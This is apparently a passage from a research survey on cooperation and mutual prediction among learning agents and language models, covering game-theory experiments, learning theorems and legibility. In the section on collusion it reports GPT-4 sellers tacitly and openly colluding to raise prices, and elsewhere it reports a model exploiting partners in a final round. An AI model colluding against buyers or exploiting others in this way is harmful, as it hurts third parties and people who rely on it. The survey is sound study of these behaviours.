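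3. They paired two extorting agents and continued training. Each agent's attempts to extort the other pushed the other towards cooperation, first within a game and then, as learning continued, from one game to the next.

Press and Dyson's fixed extortioners would have ended in mutual defection. These agents could adapt to each other, so the pressure each applied could influence the other. The third step was less reliable with standard reinforcement learning, where some pairs moved towards cooperation but later fell back into defection.

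Weis and colleagues also changed the training to see which features mattered.

| Information about the partner | Partners in training | Result between learners |
|---|---|---|
| None | Learners and fixed strategies | Cooperation |
| Told who the partner is | Learners and fixed strategies | Mutual defection |
| None | Learners only | Mutual defection |

Agents that knew more about their partners cooperated less. A likely explanation is that an agent that knows from the start that it faces another learner has no need to watch how that learner plays. It can simply defect throughout, and since its partner cannot influence it, the partner has no reason to cooperate either. Agents trained only with other learners also had little reason to develop a general ability to adapt. (With the predictive method, this version also removed the fixed strategies from the data used before training, so it differed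 from the main experiment in two ways.)

These results support an explanation of cooperation based on vulnerability to exploitation rather than mutual understanding. Each agent had to infer its partner's strategy, which made it responsive to the partner and therefore exploitable. Pressure from both sides then led the agents to cooperate. They also cooperated selectively. Partway through training, they defected at high rates once they had identified a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat.

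### Whether this counts as spontaneous social reasoning

No question, instruction or label prompted the agents to identify their partners, so the inference was spontaneous in the sense used here, even though they had learned to make it for reward. The inference also affected their actions. Weis and colleagues did not test whether the agents could suppress it.

It is less clear that the inference was social reasoning. A fixed strategy has no beliefs or goals, so identifying one means recognising a pattern of behaviour. A network that also treats other learners as patterns of behaviour could produce the same results. Both players also had all the facts of the game, so there were no false beliefs to track. The experiment is good evidence that spontaneous inference about a partner's strategy can lead to cooperation, but only indirect evidence about theory of mind.

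Weis and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the result could extend to large models, which also adapt to the text they are given and train on very varied behaviour. Their agents learned from millions of rounds of the same game, with its payoffs as their only reward, whereas a language model learns mainly from text and from feedback on many unrelated tasks.

Some large models respond to their partners' behavior. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. For GPT-5 Nano, the figures were 2.1% and 1.0%, so its partner's behavior barely affected its own.

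A responsive model may still not yield to extortion, although Weis and colleagues' frozen agent did. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds against programs that followed either an extortionate or a generous strategy. The models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners, but only 17.7% with extortionate ones. Yielding earns the highest score in a long game, and 20 rounds may have been too few for the models to learn this. Still, if large models respond to extortion by defecting, they might not reach cooperation in the way that Weis and colleagues found.

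### When longer reasoning lowers cooperation

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that models often cooperate less when they reason at length. Their title borrows a phrase from research on people who decide quickly. "Spontaneous giving" in the title means giving without deliberation, whether or not the giver thought about anybody else's mind.

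In the main game, four players each have 100 points and decide whether to keep them or put them in a common fund. The fund doubles and is divided equally, so each contribution of 100 returns 50 to the player who made it. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to write 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut contributions sharply.

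Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how often each model cooperated in a single game.

| Models without and with extended reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma: without | With | Common fund: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
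| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |

The first three rows compare different models, which may differ in more than how long they reason. The last row compares one model with extended thinking off and on, and the drops were small. But GPT-4o's fall from 96% to 33% also occurred within one model, so extra reasoning evidently can reduce cooperation, though the size of the drop varies greatly between models.

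The reasoning behind this drop appears to have been mostly calculation of payoffs. In one example from Li and Shirado, GPT-4o clarified its objective, compared the consequences of contributing and of keeping the points, and then considered uncertainty and self-interest. None of these steps involves inferring what a particular partner believes or intends. Such an inference would not have changed the answer, because keeping the points is the dominant action, meaning that it earns more whatever the others do. The experiment therefore shows that more calculation can lead a model to a dominant action, but it does not show that social reasoning makes a model selfish.

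Free-riding reduced group earnings over ten rounds of the common-fund game. Groups of four GPT-4o copies averaged 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 copies averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but GPT-4o's contributions then declined and everyone earned less. The models had no advance notice that the game would repeat, so they had little reason to consider how the others might react later.

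*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which reactions mattered more. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, each receiving 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. Contributions grew by 60% before the group shared them equally. In each round, an agent could join either a group without sanctions or one whose members could reward or punish one another at their own expense.

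Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and 69% of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. But o3-mini at its medium setting contributed 11.1 tokens and never free-rode. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini's high setting each came from a single run.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues required each agent to justify its decisions and used GPT-4o to classify the justifications. Cooperative arguments were 63 percentage points more common among agents whose cooperation grew than among those whose cooperation collapsed. Agents whose cooperation collapsed appealed more often to Nash equilibrium (by 32 points) and to the benefits of free-riding (by 28 points).

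Models reasoned about the other players both when cooperating and when free-riding. In one example, Llama considered how a large contribution might influence the others' rewards and punishments. In another, o1-mini noted that the others usually gave about 10 tokens and concluded that it should give nothing, without considering how they might respond. The researchers had asked for these justifications, which may not reveal what caused the decisions.

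### Results on newer models

More recent studies do not support a simple contrast between models that reason and models that do not. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four cooperation problems, including the prisoner's dilemma. When games were played only once, every model except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected, and Gemini 3 Flash did so both with and without reasoning. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) also found that eight of nine models defected essentially every time in a single prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-4o was again the exception.

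Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points, so defection was the correct answer. Li and Shirado gave no such instruction, and some of the earlier cooperation may have reflected a different understanding of the task. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the contrast may also have disappeared because developers now train even non-reasoning models on text from reasoning models.

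They then changed the rules to make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish agent. The table shows how much of the possible gain from full cooperation the models achieved, averaged over the four problems.

| Rule added to the game | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, whose past games and past partners' games are visible | 23% |
| New partners each round, whose own past games are visible | 32% |
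| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% |
| Binding contracts with payments between players | 80% |

The models cooperated because the rules gave them a reason to, and they most often cited their own interests to justify their choices. They frequently mentioned influencing or trusting their partner in repeated games, but rarely in games with mediators or contracts, which reduce the need to predict what a partner will do. Information about a partner's previous partners seemed to do more harm than good, although in theory it can help a player distinguish selfish defection from justified punishment.

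Affonso's results allow a closer test of reasoning because they include two models with and without extended thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by half a percentage point. Across all 25 models, cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, and which company developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was. The range is partly due to the study's design, because the most capable models played only against fixed strategies, while the others also played one another.

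The experimental set-up can affect cooperation as much as the choice of model does. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when the researchers switched off explicit reasoning, whether it could recall 80 previous rounds or none. In Affonso's cooperation games, where models usually wrote some reasoning, the same model cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its partner had cooperated. The reasoning could explain the difference, but so could the prompts, the partners or the mixture of games.

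De Melo and colleagues found that newer models distinguish better between partners and between games. With generous partners, the newer models cooperated 91.2% of the time, compared with 74.4% for an older generation without extended reasoning. In a "harmony game", where cooperating earns more whatever the partner does, the newer models always cooperated, while the older ones did so only about 60% of the time. Some of the older models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore have reflected confusion about the payoffs as much as a willingness to cooperate or exploit.

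The newer models' explanations also contain clearer social reasoning. Claude, for example, explained that it was defecting against an extortionate partner to show that it would not tolerate exploitation and to give the partner a reason to cooperate again. This is deterrence, based on a prediction of how the partner will interpret the move. But the prompts strongly cued such reasoning by describing the partner's reputation, showing its facial expressions and requiring an explanation each round, so the study does not show how much of it would have been spontaneous. The newer models also differ from the older ones in training and size, and the older ones usually did not have to explain their moves.

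Predicting a partner's behavior can still lead an agent to exploit that partner. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, although it may not have considered that the game was ending.

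### Asking bargaining agents to consider the other side

None of these studies changed only whether a model thought about its partner's mind. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) came closer, using the ultimatum game. A proposer and a responder had $10 to divide and up to five rounds to agree. Prompts made each agent greedy, fair or selfless, and told it to reason in one of five ways: answer directly, think step by step, or consider beliefs, desires and intentions (its own, the other player's, or both).

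Yadav and colleagues ran 2,700 games with six models and concluded that theory-of-mind prompts brought the agents closer to human norms than step-by-step reasoning did, and that different prompts suited the two roles. However, most of the effects of the reasoning method did not hold up when they reanalysed the data to allow for similarities between related games. The effects of the assigned personalities were more robust. For example, two agents assigned a fair personality always reached a deal.

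An agent in this study could also meet human norms without cooperating. A greedy proposer met the norm by keeping at least 70% of the money, so a prompt could improve an agent's score by making it bargain harder. The study therefore provides little evidence that thinking about the other player makes an agent more generous. It also does not directly address spontaneous reasoning, because it prompted agents to reason this way.

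### Cooperation at other people's expense

Cooperation between agents can harm people outside the game. Two competing sellers face much the same problem as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both profit if they keep their prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Buyers benefit when the sellers fail to cooperate, but the sellers' payoffs don't include that benefit.

In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) simulated such a market with two copies of GPT-4 as the sellers. The competitive price was 6, and the price that would maximise the sellers' joint profit was 8. The prompts did not tell the agents to cooperate and avoided terms such as "price war" that might reveal the purpose of the simulation. Before setting prices, each agent planned its strategy using past prices and its own sales and profits.

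When the sellers could not communicate, prices began to rise after about 200 rounds and settled near 7 by round 400. When they could talk about any subject, they began within the first 30 rounds to discuss how to raise their profits, and prices eventually approached 8. Buyers paid about 17% more than the competitive price when the sellers could not communicate and 33% more when they could. Wu and colleagues ran each version five times, with a model that is now several generations old.

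They call this "spontaneous cooperation", meaning that nobody told the agents to cooperate. Spontaneous social reasoning is narrower, and the silent sellers did not necessarily engage in it. Earlier pricing programs also reached high prices through reinforcement learning, although they took about 2,000 rounds. An agent that learns from experience that price cuts reduce its profits can stop making them without representing its rival's intentions. The conversations are better evidence of social reasoning, because the agents proposed joint plans and responded to each other's proposals.

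More recent models can sustain cooperation in repeated games, which suggests that they could also sustain high prices. A seller that expects its rival to match any price cut has little reason to make one, just as a player that expects retaliation has little reason to defect. Preventing the sellers from talking would not fully solve this, since it removed only about half of the overcharge in Wu and colleagues' market.

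## Whether agents that model each other can predict each other

Suppose a seller keeps its price high because it expects its rival to match any cut, and the rival sets its price using a similar prediction about the seller. Their predictions are circular because each depends on the other. When an agent acts on a forecast of its partner, its behaviour changes, which gives the partner reason to revise its own forecast and perhaps act differently. Acting on the first forecast can therefore make it wrong.

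In many games, agents that model each other can both predict correctly. If two drivers each expect the other to keep right, both keep right and both predictions come true. Prediction is difficult in games where, whatever definite choices the agents make, at least one would change its choice if it foresaw the other's.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two agents each show one side of a coin at the same time. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ.

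| | Mismatcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher shows heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Matcher shows tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In matching pennies, a matcher that predicts heads shows heads. A mismatcher that foresees this shows tails, so the prediction was wrong. If the matcher foresees this, it switches to tails, and if the mismatcher foresees the switch, it goes back to heads. Higher-order reasoning doesn't help, because each extra step only continues the same cycle of choices.

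The only Nash equilibrium is for both to toss a fair coin. Neither can then guess the other's next move correctly more than half the time, but each can know the exact probabilities. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), therefore define prediction in terms of probabilities. Let *p*ₜ be the probability that an agent assigns to its partner showing heads in round *t*, and *q*ₜ the actual probability. The agent learns to predict its partner if the average of (*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ)² over all rounds so far approaches zero as the game goes on.

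By this standard, a 50% forecast of heads is perfect if the partner is tossing a fair coin, but has an error of 0.25 if the partner is certain to show heads.

### A grain of truth

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave conditions under which agents learn to predict each other. In their model, players repeat one game forever, see all past actions and know their own payoffs. Each player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies its partner might be using, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It always chooses the actions that maximise its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less.

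A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives any positive probability to the strategy the partner is using. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior meets this condition, the players' forecasts become accurate with probability one, and their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

An agent can learn to predict its partner even if its prior gives the partner's actual strategy only a tiny probability. Suppose that strategy involves no randomness and the prior gives it a probability of 1/1,024. The agent must then give the partner's whole sequence of moves a probability of at least 1/1,024. Each time the agent gives the partner's actual next move a probability of one half or less, the probability of the sequence at least halves. This can happen at most ten times, however long the game lasts.

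Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy they consider cooperates until a fixed round or until the partner defects, whichever comes first, then defects forever. One strategy never defects first.

Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, as before, and another round follows with probability 0.8. An agent that is sure its partner will cooperate now expects 9 points if it defects at once. If it waits one round before defecting, it expects 10.2 − 3.2*h* points, where *h* is the probability that its partner will defect in the next round. It should cooperate for at least one more round if *h* is below three-eighths. Its best response to any prior over these strategies is to cooperate up to some round and then defect, which is also a strategy in the set. Two such agents therefore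 satisfy the condition, and eventually they either cooperate forever or defect forever.

Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat to the set breaks this property. An agent that might be facing tit-for-tat can have reason to cooperate again after defecting, to restore mutual cooperation. None of the original strategies does this, so the best response may no longer be in the set.

### Why a suitable prior is hard to find

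Foster and Young explain why a natural prior fails in matching pennies. The prior is that the partner tosses a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and that every bias is equally likely. Suppose both agents have this prior and show heads whenever they are indifferent. After three rounds, the matcher has shown three heads, and the mismatcher has shown one head and two tails. The mismatcher now thinks the matcher will show heads with 80% probability, but the matcher is certain to show tails because it expects tails from the mismatcher. Neither agent is tossing a coin, so each agent's prior gives zero probability to its partner's actual strategy.

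Adding the missing strategy to the prior works only if the set of strategies already contains every best response to beliefs about that same set. The addition changes the agent's beliefs and so may change its best response. The new best response may be missing from the partner's prior, and adding it there changes the partner's best response in turn.

John Nachbar showed, in work beginning in 1997, that several reasonable requirements on such a set cannot all hold. The conflict is easiest to see in matching pennies with deterministic strategies. Suppose the set contains the matcher's best response to its beliefs, and that swapping heads and tails in any strategy gives another strategy in the set. The mismatcher could then be using the matcher's own strategy with the sides swapped, which beats the matcher in every round. If the matcher learned to predict this partner and responded optimally,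 it would start winning. It cannot do both, because the partner's strategy reverses every move the matcher makes, including any change it makes after learning.

### When rational agents cannot learn

Nachbar's results leave open whether some cleverer way of learning would work. Foster and Young proved that in some games none does. Their theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium uses every action with positive probability, as in matching pennies. It makes the following assumptions:

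- Before play begins, a small random amount changes each payoff once and for all. The amounts are independent and come from a continuous range.
- Each player knows its own payoffs and the distribution of the random changes, but not the other player's payoffs.
- Players see all past actions and base their forecasts only on these.
- Each player exactly maximises its expected reward given its forecasts, and may care about the future to any degree as long as later rewards count for less.

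If the random changes are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. The players also don't come close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds for every prior and every learning rule, including non-Bayesian ones.

The proof is easiest to follow for players that care only about the present round. If both forecast well, they cannot both be certain to show a particular side, because one would foresee its loss and switch. So at least one must randomise, but a player that exactly maximises its reward randomises only if both sides give it exactly the same expected reward.

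Suppose the matcher earns 1.02 points for matching on heads and 0.97 for matching on tails. Heads and tails then have the same expected payoff only if the probability of heads is exactly 0.97/1.99, or about 48.74%. The matcher bases its forecast on a finite record of past moves, so at any point in the game the forecast can take only finitely many values. The chance that a payoff drawn from a continuous range makes the two choices exactly equal at one of those values is zero.

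Foster and Young need a longer argument for players that care about the future, because such players might influence each other through threats and promises. If both players forecast well, neither can expect to win much, since one's gain is almost exactly the other's loss and each can secure a roughly even score by tossing a coin. Neither can strongly favour one side, because the other would foresee this and profit. Both must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires a coincidence in the payoffs that has probability zero.

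The result depends on agents maximising their payoffs exactly. In the example, a matcher facing a fair coin earns 0.51 points by showing heads and 0.485 by showing tails, so if it tossed a coin too, it would earn only 0.0125 points a round less than by always showing heads. Two agents that accepted losses of this size could both toss coins and predict each other's probabilities perfectly. The theorem is therefore strong evidence against perfect prediction between perfect maximisers, but much weaker evidence about agents that choose with some randomness, as language models usually do.

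Foster and Young also note that an outside observer may see a regularity that the players cannot use. When each player best-responds to the other's past frequencies of heads and tails, the players' long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium, but their forecasts of the next move remain poor.

### A set that contains its own best responses

If two agents try to predict each other by running each other's programs, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither calculation ends. In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed the reflective oracle, which avoids this regress. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to answer alone. A reflective oracle is asked whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above *p*, where the program may consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the true probability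 is above *p* and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

This last rule prevents a paradox. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the rule allows the oracle to answer at random. Matching pennies has the same circular structure and is also solved by choosing each option half the time at random.

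Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build the first large class of strategies that contains its own best responses. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, who include two of the earlier authors, corrected and extended the argument. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Take every strategy that a program can compute with the help of one shared oracle. These programs can be put in a list, so a prior can give each of them a positive probability.
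2. Combine the strategies into a forecast of an unknown partner that gives some weight to each. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program on the list can compute such a forecast.
3. Estimate how much each action is worth against that forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program with the oracle can do this to any precision.
4. To choose between actions A and B, worth *V*(A) and *V*(B), construct a program that outputs 1 with probability (*V*(A) − *V*(B) + 1)/2. Ask the oracle whether this is above one half, and take A if it answers yes. If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, for example, the probability is 0.55 and the agent takes A.

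The fourth step is necessary because a program that used only estimates would never finish comparing two equal values. With the oracle, the best response is also on the list, so the agents satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition. In matching pennies, two of these agents that care mostly about the present eventually show each side about half the time, although their design doesn't require them to randomise.

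### Accurate forecasts without good play

Kalai and Lehrer assume that players know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues show that players without this knowledge can predict each other accurately and still play badly. Suppose that in matching pennies the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher wins two-thirds of the rounds. Each believes that any change in its behaviour will probably cost it all future reward, so neither tries anything else. Both learn to forecast accurately what happens while they keep to these patterns, but the mismatcher could win every round by showing tails, tails, heads.

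Agents can avoid this trap by using Thompson sampling. An agent occasionally picks one hypothesis at random, with each weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true, so it tries actions that its beliefs would otherwise rule out. Both papers show that if all agents do this, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches one, even if they don't know the game at the start.

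In the setting with an unknown game, these agents also fit the definition of spontaneous social reasoning in one respect, because nobody tells them that other agents exist. They consider partners with beliefs and plans only because some of the programs on their list contain such partners. Whether this is theory of mind depends on whether the surviving hypotheses represent a partner's beliefs, and the theorems do not require that they do.

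### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

Wyeth and colleagues explain that Foster and Young's result does not apply to theirs because they require payoffs to be computable, whereas Foster and Young let payoffs vary by arbitrary real numbers. A payoff drawn from a continuous range is almost certainly not computable. The oracle can also influence the agents' forecasts, because it assigns the missing probabilities when a program never finishes. It can set these so that two actions are worth exactly the same, which Foster and Young's continuous payoffs rule out.

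Nachbar's result also requires every randomising strategy in the set to have a deterministic counterpart, which always takes an action that the original takes with at least some minimum probability. The oracle's random answers allow strategies that have no such counterpart, which is another reason the result does not apply.

Real software stores payoffs with finite precision, so strictly speaking it does not meet Foster and Young's assumption either. But an exact tie would be very unlikely, and real software has no reflective oracle to produce one.

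### From the construction to a program

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues, who call their solution "purely theoretical", proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means a program can make successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody can tell when they have settled.

Their procedure is far from practical. At stage *k*, it searches for consistent answers to the first *k* questions, expressed as probabilities in multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It checks each candidate by running the programs for *k* steps, and returns to an earlier stage if no extension works. There are (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ candidates at stage *k*, or about 10³⁰ for the first ten questions. The search need not examine them all, but a useful agent would need answers to many more than ten questions.

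All the agents must also use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and their answers can differ wherever the rules allow more than one, so a shared oracle partly plays the role of a convention in a coordination problem. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming a shared oracle for people in general, but speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture. It may be more plausible for copies of one AI system, which could at least share an approximation of the same oracle.

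### Agents that predict themselves

The agents discussed so far forecast their partners but treat their own choices as separate from the world they are forecasting. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis such an agent holds describes a whole "universe", including the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. The agent updates its beliefs using both the action it takes and what it then observes.

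An agent's prior can link its own behaviour to that of others. For example, if an agent thinks its partner may be running the same program, its own choice is evidence about the partner's choice. Meulemans and colleagues call such links functional similarities. They can arise because the agents come from the same base model, or because each has independently found the same solution to a problem. If the prior contains no such links, an agent that chooses the best plan under its beliefs behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

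They argue that a preference for simple hypotheses creates these links automatically. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe an agent. Describing two unrelated agents then takes about 200 bits, but describing two copies takes little more than 100, so the prior gives copies a much higher probability. If the partner is a copy, the shorter description also lowers the upper bound on the agent's total prediction error from about 200 bits to about 100, though the actual error may not fall.

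Like Wyeth and colleagues' agents, these agents learn to predict each other if their priors contain a grain of truth, which here must also cover the agent's own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such priors exist, using either reflective oracles or a similar device of their own. They call the result "infinite-order theory of mind", meaning that the agents' predictions of one another are consistent at every order of reasoning. This result also describes an ideal agent, not a practical algorithm.

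### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and has conclusive proof that its partner is an exact copy. Meulemans and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *q* be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as the agent, whether the agent cooperates or defects. If the agent treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's, it expects 2*q* points from cooperating and *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*, from defecting. Cooperating is better if *q* is above three-quarters. With an exact copy that always makes the same choice, *q* is 1, so cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1.

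This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. A causal decision theorist objects that the agent's choice has no effect on the copy's. If the copy cooperates, defecting earns 3 points instead of 2, and if it defects, 1 instead of 0. On this view, cooperating because it would be a sign that the copy cooperates is like forcing a barometer's needle to "fair" in the hope of better weather.

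Evidential decision theorists reply that the objection relies on outcomes that cannot occur. Forcing a barometer's needle breaks its connection with the weather, but an agent that reasons its way to a choice stays connected to a copy running the same reasoning. Two runs of the same program with the same input cannot end with one cooperating and the other defecting, so it is misleading to hold the copy's choice fixed while varying the agent's.

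A causal decision theorist can accept that the choices always match and still deny that one influences the other. On this view, agents that defect get less because they are in a situation that rewards a mistaken way of reasoning. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat its choice as an outside intervention in the world or as one more fact about it. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential approach because it allows new forms of cooperation and because current AI models learn conditional probabilities. These are good reasons to study such agents, but they do not answer the causal objection. Theorists on both sides can agree, however, that a designer who writes one program for both copies causes both choices, and gets a better result for each copy by writing a program that cooperates with its copies.

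### Learning that the partner is a copy

Agents rarely have conclusive proof that they face a copy, so Meulemans and colleagues also consider two identical agents that must infer it. The agents play repeatedly but care only about the present round, so fear of retaliation plays no part. Each begins with a probability *α* that its partner is a copy. Otherwise it assumes that the partner is an independent draw from the same range of strategies. Let *m* be the probability that an unrelated agent would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, the probability that the partner is a copy is

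*α* / (*α* + (1 − *α*)*m*)

With the payoffs above, the agent should cooperate once this exceeds one half. The table assumes that *α* is 10% and that *m* halves in each of the first few rounds.

| Rounds of mutual defection | *m* | Probability that the partner is a copy | Expected gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | −0.80 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 18% | −0.64 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 31% | −0.38 |
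| 3 | 1/8 | 47% | −0.06 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 64% | 0.28 |

Both agents defect for four rounds and then cooperate forever, since they continue to match. If the prior *α* is too small to outweigh the probability that an unrelated agent would always defect, they never cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues call the result of such learning a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's action is best according to its own beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also have common knowledge of how their behaviour may be linked, which they use to judge what would happen if one of them acted differently. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent assumes that the others' strategies would stay the same. Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium because, if one twin defected, the other would too.

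A weakness of the subjective version is that two unrelated agents could each wrongly believe that the other will cooperate only if they cooperate too. Both would cooperate, and neither would discover the mistake, because neither would test the belief by defecting. Their forecasts of each other would still be accurate.

Private randomness helped identical agents choose different options in the coordination game, but it also weakens the evidence that an agent's choice provides about a copy, which makes cooperation harder to justify here. Suppose two copies of a language model each cooperate with the same unknown probability, with every value equally likely at first, but draw their random numbers separately. If one cooperates, the probability that the other does too is only two-thirds. By the formula above, cooperating is then worth 1.33 points and defecting 1.67, so even an evidential reasoner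 should defect.

### Predictions by real models

These theorems describe agents with unlimited computation in games that never end, so we have to measure how well two language models predict each other over 50 rounds.

Xie and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play a hide-and-seek game with the same structure as matching pennies, and the model's main difficulty was predicting its opponent. The opponents were programs, some of which adapted to the model, but none was another language model with reasoning of its own.

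In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence*, language models forecast each other's actions, which is closer to mutual prediction. Claude's errors were fairly small, which shows that one model can forecast others reasonably well in some settings, at least when prompted. But forecasts of actions don't show whether a model could estimate how likely each action was.

Experiments with copies of the same model give even less direct evidence of prediction. When copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked over forks, or copies of other models failed to choose the same word, the researchers recorded what the copies did but not what they expected each other to do. Copies can make the same choice out of shared habit, without predicting anything. They can also predict the odds of each other's choices correctly and still choose differently, if each knows that the other is tossing a coin.

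The networks that Weis and colleagues trained to predict whole games, including their own moves, resemble a simple form of Meulemans and colleagues' agents. But their cooperation apparently came from mutual pressure, and similar networks defected when they had information about what kind of partner they faced. These results give no sign that the networks used their own choices as evidence about a similar partner, although information about a partner's kind does not establish that it is an exact copy.

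Researchers can measure how likely a language model is to make a given move, which is very hard to do with people. They can stop a game of matching pennies, run one player many times from the same point, and estimate *q*ₜ from how often it shows heads. A separate copy of the other player, given the same history, can supply the forecast *p*ₜ, so that asking for it does not influence the copy that is playing. The average of (*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ)² estimates Foster and Young's measure of error. Repeating the test with pairs of copies and pairs of different models would show whether similarity improves prediction. Counting correct guesses would not be enough, because even a perfect forecaster is right only half the time about a partner that tosses a fair coin.

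## Whether people can predict agents that model each other

Researchers can rerun a language model many times to measure how likely it is to make a given move. People who trade with AI agents or supervise them can rarely do this, and they usually want to know more than an agent's next move.

### Four things to predict

A person may want to predict an agent's next action, its response to a new partner, the outcome for a group of agents, or the reasons behind an action. Someone who can predict one of these may not be able to predict the others. The game in which two agents earn points by choosing different options gives an example of each.

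Suppose both agents toss a coin after each match to decide whether to switch. Nobody can predict either agent's next choice, but the pair will almost certainly stop matching, since the chance that they still match after ten rounds of tosses is 1 in 1,024. An agent that always reasons at order 1 makes predictable choices, but the outcome for the pair depends on its partner's order. If an agent adapts to its partner, a person who watches it play a hundred rounds with one partner may still be unable to predict how it will treat the next. Agents of orders 0 and 2 behave identically in this game, so a person can predict both perfectly without knowing that only one of them is reasoning about its partner.

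### Predictable and legible behaviour

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, which depends on P(*ξ* | *g*), the probability of the motion *ξ* given the goal *g*. It is legible if it reveals the goal to an observer who does not know it, which depends on P(*g* | *ξ*).

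For example, a robot arm is about to reach for one of two cups side by side, and the observer thinks the arm is equally likely to reach for either. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Start of the motion | Probability if the goal is the left cup | Probability if the goal is the right cup | Observer's probability for the left cup afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.70 | 0.70 | 50% |
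| Swing to the left | 0.28 | 0.02 | 93% |
| Swing to the right | 0.02 | 0.28 | 7% |

When a robot is reaching for the left of two cups, an observer would expect it to move straight ahead, but that motion doesn't show which cup it is reaching for. Swinging left is less expected but makes the goal almost obvious. Dragan and colleagues' experiments confirmed that making a robot's motion predictable can conflict with making its goal clear.

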